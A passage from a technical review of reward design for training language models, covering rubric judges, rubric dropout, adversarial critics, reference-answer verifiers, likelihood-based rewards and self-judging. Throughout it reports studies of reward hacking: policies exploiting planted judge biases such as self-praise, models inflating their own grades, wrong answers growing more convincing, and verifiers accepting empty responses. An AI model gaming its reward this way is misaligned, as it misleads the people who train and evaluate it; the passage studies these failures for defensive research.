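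The same problem limits HealthBench as a test of the trained policies. About 76% of the weight in its rubrics also rewards the presence of something, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer and more complete answers, even as judges without the rubric like its answers less. This happened to the policy trained by the strong judge.

### When exploitation starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the biases themselves. One judge scores each response against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as a sentence in which the response praises itself, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. Because the two scores are separate, the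 researchers can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on an instruction-following dataset, planting four biases one at a time in each. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They date the start of exploitation to when the bonus from the bias visibly inflates the average reward and the feature it favors has become common among the highest-scoring responses.

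| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm or reassuring phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good response contains the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. A plausible explanation is that GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring response. Self-praise appears mostly in bad answers, whose low rubric scores offset its bonus, while reassuring phrases appear about as often in good answers as in bad ones, so their bonus is not offset in this way. However, there were only six runs,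 and exploitation of the reassuring phrases began just eight steps after the measurement ended, so their ratio may already include some of it.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In every run except the one with the rigid format, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how quickly the format spread.

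Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1 instead. A bias that the model is slow to exploit can therefore still do serious damage, and a short trial run could easily miss it. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation without seeing the separate scores. It found a starting point in all six runs, while a simpler monitor that checked each sampled step in isolation missed three.

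### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A model gains most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, also mostly at Scale AI) makes that reward unreliable by dropping a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step and computing the reward from the rest. It scores all responses in a group on the same subset, because GRPO compares their scores with each other. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

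Dropping criteria adds noise without changing which responses come out ahead on average. The noise is largest for a response whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one response leads its group's average by 10 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first response and only about 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than broad improvement, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

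They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to HealthBench's hard questions and to ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's best score and its average over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
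| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changes the best score but reduces the decline that follows. In science, stopping training at the peak would have helped far more. The model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average of either dropout run. Dropout is therefore mainly useful when developers can't tell when to stop.

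When two criteria are nearly the same, dropping one leaves the other to reward the shortcut, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. Most of these results come from single runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which scored 26.2 in one run with ordinary dropout and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 in the run without dropout. The reported 2.8-point gain from dropping similar criteria together compares the better of two such runs with the worse run of ordinary dropout. Comparing the worse of the two with the better run of ordinary dropout would have shown a loss of 1.1 points. The medical gains may therefore be mostly noise, though the large improvement in science is harder to dismiss.

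Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Sonnet graded with rubrics too, so these results don't show whether dropout makes responses more accurate or concise in ways the rubrics omit. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that problem with a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training starts.

### A critic that names the likeliest flaw

A grader can look for whatever is wrong with a particular response instead of checking a fixed list. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to do this. In the main experiment, the policy writes a short biography and the critic flags one claim as false. An external checker then compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. Both models then train on the results.

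A response satisfies every criterion exactly when it satisfies the one it is most likely to fail. If a critic could always find that criterion, checking it alone would be equivalent to checking them all, even if there were too many to list.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this method and with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim. On eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with the critic and to 86.7% with FactTune-FS. Training with the critic took about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for FactTune-FS. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes a test that the code might fail, the method scored slightly higher on average than training on fixed test cases (53.2 versus 52.3).

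Wu and colleagues then tested whether the Wikipedia check mattered by replacing it with random verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way ended up slightly less accurate than before training (60.7% against 61.9%), which suggests that the critic is useful only with a reliable check on its claims.

Freezing the critic caused a different failure. In programming, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned to avoid the errors the critic tested for. When the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%. In the biographies, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims than the trained critic, 82.5% against 81.7%. But the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic.

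This is the reverse of what happened with rubrics, which reward including things and so encourage long answers with more errors. A reward for avoiding errors encourages short answers that say less. Wu and colleagues limited the problem by fixing the number of sentences, which isn't possible for most writing.

The method also depends on being able to check the flaw the critic names. Wikipedia can be used to check a date of birth, but there is no similar source for checking whether an essay is one-sided.

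### A judge that keeps learning

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside check and retrains the judge itself. A Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers. In each iteration, the Challenger trains to write tasks on which the Solver scores poorly, and the Solver then trains to score well on them. Finally, the Judge trains on pairs of fresh answers to score the better one higher.

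It is hard to know which answer is better without asking the Judge, but relying on the Judge would reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead infer which answer is better from how each was produced. In one kind of pair, they rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, they rank an answer that the models assembled from solved subtasks above one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

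The table gives average benchmark scores for the version built on Qwen3-4B.

| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Retrained Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The two versions improved together for three iterations. The version with the frozen Judge then levelled off, while the one with the retrained Judge kept improving through the tenth. Retraining mattered most on open-ended tasks, although the version with the frozen Judge still achieved more than half of the improvement there.

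Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether the assumed rankings were right. It picked the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It picked the assembled answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration and in fewer than half until the fourth, after which the figure rose to between 70% and 80%. So for the first three iterations, the Judge was trained on one set of labels that was mostly wrong. Training may have worked anyway because the Judge started as a competent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and because the other set of labels was mostly right. The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to the self-play loop, since Skywork-Reward-V2's developers had already trained it on preference data.

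### What a moving standard gives up

RLAC's critic and J-Zero's Judge don't share the policy's weights, but both learn from its responses, so the same response can earn a different reward a few hundred steps later. This closes loopholes that a fixed grader would leave open, but a change in reward no longer shows whether the policy is getting better or worse.

When a group's reward falls after a rubric edit, either the policy or the rubric could be responsible. *HarnessRL* (2026), a system that edits rubrics during training, separates the two by scoring one recorded group of responses with both the old and the new rubric. In *RARE* (2026), new criteria replace those that no longer separate good responses from bad, and the judge rescores the same responses before the policy trains on them. The standard needed to reach the maximum score therefore changes, though the maximum itself stays the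 same. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) warns that rubric updates can come too early, too late or for no reason, and bases them on how well the current rewards distinguish between responses.

A more serious danger is that the grader and the policy go wrong together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two can settle on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them. RLAC's experiment with random verdicts supports the general point, since a critic that kept adapting without a reliable check left the policy worse than no training would have. Wikipedia is a strong outside check because neither model can change it. J-Zero's assumed rankings are a weaker one because they depend on how capable the models are. The outside audit that exposed the early errors was not part of training.

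*Who Drifted* (2026) describes an inexpensive safeguard for monitoring deployed systems. People grade a fixed set of responses once, and the judge regularly rescores them. Since the responses and human grades stay fixed, any change in the judge's scores must come from the judge. The same check would work during training, but only for the kinds of response in the set. A policy that has found a new way to exploit the judge is writing responses unlike those, so catching it would require new human grades of its current responses.

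## Rewards built from a reference answer

A reference answer stays fixed when the policy or grader changes, but the response must still be compared with it. A separate model can judge whether the two match, a program can compare their wording, or the trainer can measure the probability the policy assigns to the reference after generating its own reasoning. These methods can fail in different ways, and they differ in how much they penalize a good answer that is unlike the reference.

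### A model decides whether the answers match

Simple rules cannot mark many exam questions. According to *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, by researchers at Tencent AI Lab and Soochow University, only 60.3% of mathematics problems have a single numerical answer that a rule can check. Across a wider range of subjects, the share is 45.4%.

The researchers trained on two Chinese question sets, which they translated into English. One has 773,000 school mathematics questions, with reference answers that are often several dozen words long. The other has 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and psychology. The exam questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

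The verifier is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and returns a verdict of match or no match. The reward can be the verdict (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) or the probability the verifier assigns to a match, which the paper calls a soft reward.

Running a large verifier on every response takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 160,000 responses, collected during a preliminary training run. Because these responses came from a policy in training, they had the same uneven quality and odd formatting as those the small verifier would later grade.

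The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training on 30,000 questions from each collection. The reinforcement learning runs used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm.

| Training | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised training on the references | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Rule: the reference appears in the response | 57.2% | 24.2% |
| Rule: word overlap with the reference | 41.7% | 20.3% |
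| 72B verifier, soft reward | 62.3% | 30.3% |
| 7B verifier, soft reward | 62.2% | 31.2% |

The small verifier did as well as the large one, and on college subjects the policy trained with it beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself by 8.6 points. In a separate experiment, the gap between verifiers and rules widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. College accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the small verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule, perhaps because a longer run gives the policy more time to fit the rule's mistakes.

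One weakness of the test is that its grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also produced the verdicts that the small verifier learned from, so a policy that exploited their shared mistakes would look better than it was. The grader's verdicts did agree closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Conference slides on the paper (Suzuki, 2026, *SNLP2026*) give a kappa of 0.857 for agreement with human graders. But the rubric experiments showed that a judge with high average agreement can still give a lot of undeserved credit.

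The benefit of soft rewards is less certain. On college subjects, they improved scores over plain verdicts from the small verifier by 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with a second algorithm, but made no difference with a third. Suzuki reports that only about 9.8% of the soft rewards on one mathematics dataset were intermediate values, so most were close to plain verdicts.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that verifiers of this kind sometimes accepted responses with no content. Adding truncated responses to the training data as examples of wrong answers produced verifiers, called Master-RM, that resisted the empty responses and remained accurate on ordinary ones. The 7-billion-parameter version judged 94.5% of cases correctly in one public test and 84.4% in another.

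### Rules compare the texts

Training with the word-overlap rule in the table made the policy worse at mathematics. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLVRR, a more selective comparison for open-ended instructions. A language model selects what to compare before training starts, and ordinary code computes the reward.

For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a response must address. For each key point, it then picks one- or two-word keywords from the reference. Together, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference.

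During training, a program finds the keywords in the response and lists them in order, including repeats. It compares this list with the same list for the reference by finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of keywords that appears in both lists in the same order. The score for a key point is

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list

and the content reward is the average over all key points.

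Suppose the prompt asks why the central bank might cut rates, and the reference mentions "inflation", "hiring" and "speech" once each, in that order. A response that does the same scores 3/3. A response that swaps the first two scores 2/3. A response that says "inflation" six times before mentioning the other two in order scores 3/8, because the repeats lengthen its list.

This penalty for repetition is important. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the response, the policy wrote very long answers to cover as many keywords as possible. Its average test score was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

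For style, GPT-4o-mini writes small Python functions that check whether a response resembles the reference in properties such as length and formatting, and it gives each function a weight. The style reward is the weighted sum of the checks, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. Jiang and colleagues also ran the checks on the references and dropped prompts whose reference scored below 0.7 on both content and style.

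They trained on 10,000 prompts, using references that GPT-4o-mini had written. The table gives average scores on five tests of open-ended instruction following.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised, 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised, 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
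| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR clearly beats supervised training on the same 10,000 prompts. Its advantage over supervised training on ten times as much data is only 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger, though Jiang and colleagues call it substantial.

Its lead over the reward model comes mostly from two of the five tests, IFEval and FollowBench, which measure whether a response obeys explicit constraints. They account for about three quarters of the lead for the smaller model and four fifths for the larger. On the other three tests, the lead was at most 1.6 points. Programmatic checks seem to be best at teaching a model to meet the kind of requirement a program can check. They added 0.7% to the time per training step compared with random rewards, while the reward model added 8.3%.

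### Good answers unlike the reference

Under RLVRR's content formula, the reference scores 1, so a response can't score higher by being better than the reference. A good response that takes a different approach will usually score lower than a dull paraphrase of the reference.

Suppose the reference for the essay on the causes of the First World War stresses the alliance system. A response that instead argues that German domestic politics drove the decision for war scores 0.1 for content, while a lifeless paraphrase of the reference scores 0.8. If both score 0.8 for style and the reward averages the two scores, their rewards are 0.45 and 0.80, and GRPO makes the more original essay less likely, however good it is.

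The penalty mainly affects approaches that are already rare. If every response in the group had blamed domestic politics, all of them would have had low rewards, and subtracting the group's average would have removed most of the penalty. When only one response in eight does so, most of its penalty remains after the subtraction, so training tends to narrow the range of arguments the policy makes.

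To soften the penalty on good answers that differ from the reference, Jiang and colleagues use three references and take the best match for each key point. This raised the average score only from 30.7 to 31.1. Such answers may have been rare in their data, or the three references may have been too similar to cover different approaches.

They also checked whether the policy's responses had become less varied, by sampling five per prompt and measuring how much their wording overlapped. The overlap was almost the same as with the reward model (24.0 against 23.9). This is reassuring about wording, but five differently worded essays could still all make the same argument.

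A model verifier is more tolerant because it can accept the same answer in different words. It still rejects a different answer, which is usually right for an exam question and wrong for an essay. Another option is to have a judge compare each response with the reference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes using this method with a fixed reference on tasks without a checkable answer, and rewarding each response according to its chance of winning the comparison. An essay with a different thesis can then earn full reward if the judge prefers it. But the judge again has to assess overall quality, which gives it discretion that a matching task would have removed. The developers had to add a penalty for excessive length, and when training the judge they penalised correct preferences reached through faulty reasoning.

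### The policy's own probability of the reference

Zhou and colleagues do without a verifier or rules. Their method, VeriFree, starts from the usual reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning that the policy writes, a for its answer and a* for the reference. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is

Σ π_θ(a | x, z) · 1[a = a*] = π_θ(a* | x, z)

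where the sum runs over all possible answers. Every term is zero except the one for the reference, so the expected reward is simply the probability that the policy gives the reference after that reasoning. There is no need to sample an answer and check it. Call this probability R. Averaging it over the reasoning the policy might write gives the objective:

J(θ) = E[ π_θ(a* | x, z) ] = E[ R ]

R contains the policy's weights, so the gradient has the usual extra term, E[∇R]. Here ∇R = R · ∇log π_θ(a* | x, z), which gives

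∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇log π_θ(z | x) ] + E[ R · ∇log π_θ(a* | x, z) ]

The first term makes a piece of reasoning more likely in proportion to the probability that the reasoning gives the reference answer. The second term is supervised training on the reference answer, with more weight when the reasoning already makes that answer likely.

The policy writes eight responses to each question. The training program replaces the answer in each response with the reference answer and computes the reference's probability in a single pass through the network. In the first term, it subtracts the average R of the other seven responses from each response's R. Zhou and colleagues prove that this method's gradient estimates vary no more than those from sampling and checking answers. For example, if the policy has a 60% chance of giving the reference answer after some reasoning, a sampled answer earns 1 with that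 probability and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives 0.6.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields and compared VeriFree with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, its score rose from 31.0% to 38.0% with VeriFree and to 37.1% with the verifier. The two methods were nearly tied for the smallest model. VeriFree therefore matches a small verifier without the compute needed to run one, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a large verifier.

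The derivation assumes that only one string is correct. If the policy reasons perfectly but writes "8/5" half the time and "1.6" the other half, its reward is only 0.5. The penalty on answers unlike the reference is at its strictest here, since even a change of notation lowers the reward. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues gave a small model several equivalent versions of each mathematics answer, and its scores improved slightly.

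### Taking the logarithm

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a different goal, which is to maximise the log-probability of the reference averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. They can't estimate the gradient of this quantity without bias from samples, because the logarithm is outside the average. Their method, JEPO, uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

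log E[ π_θ(a* | x, z) ] ≥ E[ log π_θ(a* | x, z) ]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the goal, and pushing it up has the gradient

E[ log R · ∇log π_θ(z | x) ] + E[ ∇log π_θ(a* | x, z) ]

The reward for the reasoning is now log R, and the supervised term has the same weight after every piece of reasoning.

Suppose the policy writes one of two pieces of reasoning with equal probability. It gives the reference a probability of 0.6 after the good one and 0.1 after the poor one. The average probability is 0.35, and its logarithm is about −1.05. The separate logarithms are −0.51 and −2.30, which average about −1.41, so the bound is 0.36 too low. It would be exact only if the reference had the same probability after both pieces of reasoning.

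Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. The averaging also changes how much the policy learns from the reference after each piece of reasoning. The table gives the objective and the weights for a batch containing both pieces.

| Objective | Value | Weight after good reasoning | Weight after poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
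| VeriFree | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| JEPO, separate logarithms | −1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| JEPO, logarithm of the average | −1.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Zhou and colleagues criticise the equal weights. If the policy reasons that 7 apples are left and the reference is 6, JEPO still trains it to write 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Judging by the table, this applies mainly to the version with separate logarithms. In the other version, better reasoning gets more weight, but the weights always add up to 1, so the policy is trained on the reference at full strength even when all its reasoning is poor.

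Tang and colleagues found that the tighter version of JEPO did about as well on test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, as reinforcement learning with a program checking the answers. They then used a broader collection in which a program couldn't check at least 40% of the answers. There, JEPO improved more slowly on the program's score but did slightly better when a judge model also looked for correct answers the program missed. A hybrid that used JEPO only when none of the sampled answers passed the program's check did well on both measures.

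### Does it matter that the policy computes its own reward?

All these methods have label independence, but they differ in how they compare the response with the reference.

| Comparison | Parameter independence | How the reward can rise without a better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verifier | Yes | Wording that the verifier wrongly accepts |
| Keyword and style rules | Yes | Copying the reference's keywords and format |
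| The policy's own probability | No | Memorising the reference |

A policy scored on the probability of a fixed text can't raise its reward just by becoming more lenient, as a policy that judges its own work can. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the policy can make the reference more probable only by making other answers less probable. With VeriFree, the average reward is exactly how often the policy would write the reference, so a rise in reward on the training questions always means more matching answers. A grader also can't misread the final answer, because the training program discards the policy's answer and scores only the reasoning.

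The reward can still rise without better reasoning. A policy that has memorised that the answer to a question is 6 will give 6 a high probability after any reasoning, including reasoning that ends in 7. Tang and colleagues found that a heavy weight on JEPO's supervised term led to this kind of overfitting on short answers, so they kept the weight small. VeriFree limits the problem automatically, because it gives the reference answer little weight when the reasoning makes that answer improbable. The low weight also protects the policy from some wrong references, but it slows learning on hard questions where the reference is right and the policy can't reach it yet.

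Memorising is at least easy to detect, because it doesn't help on new questions. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. But any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated, so the test scores themselves are better evidence than the correlation. These scores suggest that the lack of parameter independence does little harm when answers are short and fixed.

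### Long references

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. If better reasoning raised each token's probability to 0.91, the text would be nine times as probable, but the reward would increase by only about 6 billionths. A policy trained with VeriFree would learn almost nothing from the difference. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

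The logarithm avoids this problem, since the same improvement raises the log-probability from −21.1 to −18.9. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability of the reference as a reward, to give a finer signal than right or wrong. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the average probability of the individual tokens, which in this example would rise from 0.90 to 0.91.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. When the models always chose the most likely next token, training with any of these rewards gave about the same accuracy on short mathematics answers as training with a reward for matching the reference answer. For Llama on MATH, accuracy was 42.7% with the matching reward, 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 44.2% with VeriFree's reward. When the model sampled its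 answers from its own probabilities, log-probability training did worse (34.7%, against 41.4% for both of the others), probably because it teaches the model to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

They then trained on two datasets with long references, one of mathematical proofs and one of general instructions (Alpaca). The table gives Llama's results. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference, so lower is better. Reasoning length is in tokens, including a few for formatting.

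| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about the proofs from VeriFree's reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other rewards worked only as well as supervised training, and the written reasoning almost disappeared because the policy could predict the reference better without reasoning first. The process became little more than supervised training, but took more compute.

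Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that even before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference, which would explain why training shortened it. Penalising short reasoning or holding the policy closer to the original model preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. They suggest that a long answer may let the model reason internally as it predicts the tokens. A related explanation is that the model sees all the preceding reference text when it predicts each token. Halfway through a proof, for example, the first half is probably a better guide to the next line than the model's own reasoning.

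Tang and colleagues had a more encouraging result on a similar set of proofs, where JEPO predicted the references better than supervised training did, with both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Much of the improvement came from the supervised term, and without it the model levelled off at a worse score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches, so with enough computing power, reasoning may start to help on long texts. But both teams measured only how well the models predict existing proofs, and a model can get better at that without writing any correct proofs itself.

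## A model trained on its own judgments

Developers can also have the policy judge its own responses without a reference answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an early version of this method, Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024). One model generates several responses to a prompt, scores them, and is then trained to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.

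Training a model on its own judgments requires no labelled answers and no second model. Proponents also expect the judge, unlike a frozen one, to improve along with the policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a policy that scores its own responses against rubrics on hard-to-verify tasks while also being trained to judge. DeepSeek says this needed only a small set of human annotations.

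Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, make the strongest experimental case for training a model on its own judgments. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics. The model's score on the hard prompts, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.446 when a frozen copy of the starting model was the judge during training, and to 0.500 when the policy judged itself throughout. The self-judging policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not decline, and its training used half as many GPUs as training with the frozen judge.

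But physicians had written the criteria, and the policy judged only whether it had met them. Its answers also became longer and less clear. On the same benchmark, self-judging failed for Qwen3-8B in the cheap-judge experiments. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nearly as much from its own verdicts as from those of larger judges. However, its method converts verdicts into rewards differently.

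### Keeping a self-judge strict

A model that judges its own responses can raise its reward by approving bad ones, as happened in the unprotected run by Dash and colleagues. In their example, a response to a request for two mystery books meets four of five criteria but leaves out the authors. If the model wrongly marks the fifth criterion as met, its reward rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

Soft-SVeRL, the protected version, has the model vote several times on each criterion and passes the criterion only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". This filters out most occasional mistakes but lets habitual ones through slightly more often. If each vote has a 40% chance of being a wrong "yes", eight votes let the mistake through only 5% of the time. If the chance is 90%, eight votes let it through 96% of the time.

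To correct habitual mistakes, Dash and colleagues also train the model as a judge. Some training examples have known labels. Others are the model's own recent responses, which it labels by voting on each criterion, leaving out those where the vote was close. A penalty also makes "yes" votes less likely on responses that failed at least one criterion. As written, the rule penalises "yes" votes even on criteria that such a response meets, which may be why a heavy penalty worked less well than a light one.

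| Training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, heavy penalty | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, light penalty | 75.6% |
| The same, plus the model's recent responses | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes | 77.0% |

These runs lasted 100 steps. With GPT-OSS-20B as an outside judge, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps, so self-judging probably missed much of the possible improvement. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of under a point between neighbouring rows could easily be chance. Every protected run used labelled examples, so the method did not achieve the label-free training that makes self-judging attractive.

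### When the grade is the reward

Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested the most direct form of self-judging. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and that grade became its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. A third condition had no self-grading.

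When Llama's own grade was its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the model did not grade itself. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it was not. On reviews and arithmetic, separating the grade from the reward eliminated this inflation. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right.

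Unsurprisingly, a model learns to write a high number when that number is its reward. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret because Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so part of the apparent overconfidence may come from the measure. Comparing the conditions avoids this problem and shows that linking the number to reward caused much of the inflation.

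Freezing the judge would stop its grading from becoming more lenient, but the policy can still raise its reward by writing wrong answers that the judge is more likely to mark correct.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this second effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers that a program can check. Zhou compared each final answer with the dataset's correct one, but never showed the result to the judge or used it in training. Zhou could then see whether the policy's accuracy rose along with the judge's approval.

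Zhou also stopped the policy from reasoning at length by switching off its thinking mode and requiring a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format. Under this restriction, Qwen3-4B solved only about 21% of the problems, while models that could reason solved 76% to 88%. The restriction produces many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject, without changing the task or the judge.

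Training used preference pairs instead of GRPO. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the same model judged them without seeing the correct answer. Each pair had an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question, and the update made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou ran two rounds, each with new questions.

On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy stayed at about 0.20. To find out whether the judge had become more lenient, Zhou had the original judge mark the new answers on a smaller set of 128 problems. The original judge accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

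When Zhou used the exact-match check as the reward and kept everything else the same, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from training on preference pairs. But even this perfect reward raised accuracy by only about three points. The policy had little room to improve with its reasoning suppressed, so the experiment shows how self-judging behaves when accuracy is hard to raise.

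Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a different pattern on GSM8K when the policy could reason. They rewarded Qwen3-4B-Base according to the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an exact-match reward. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The responses filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

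Self-judging can therefore work well while the policy can still make real improvements, and a short run may end before it fails. Failure isn't inevitable either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

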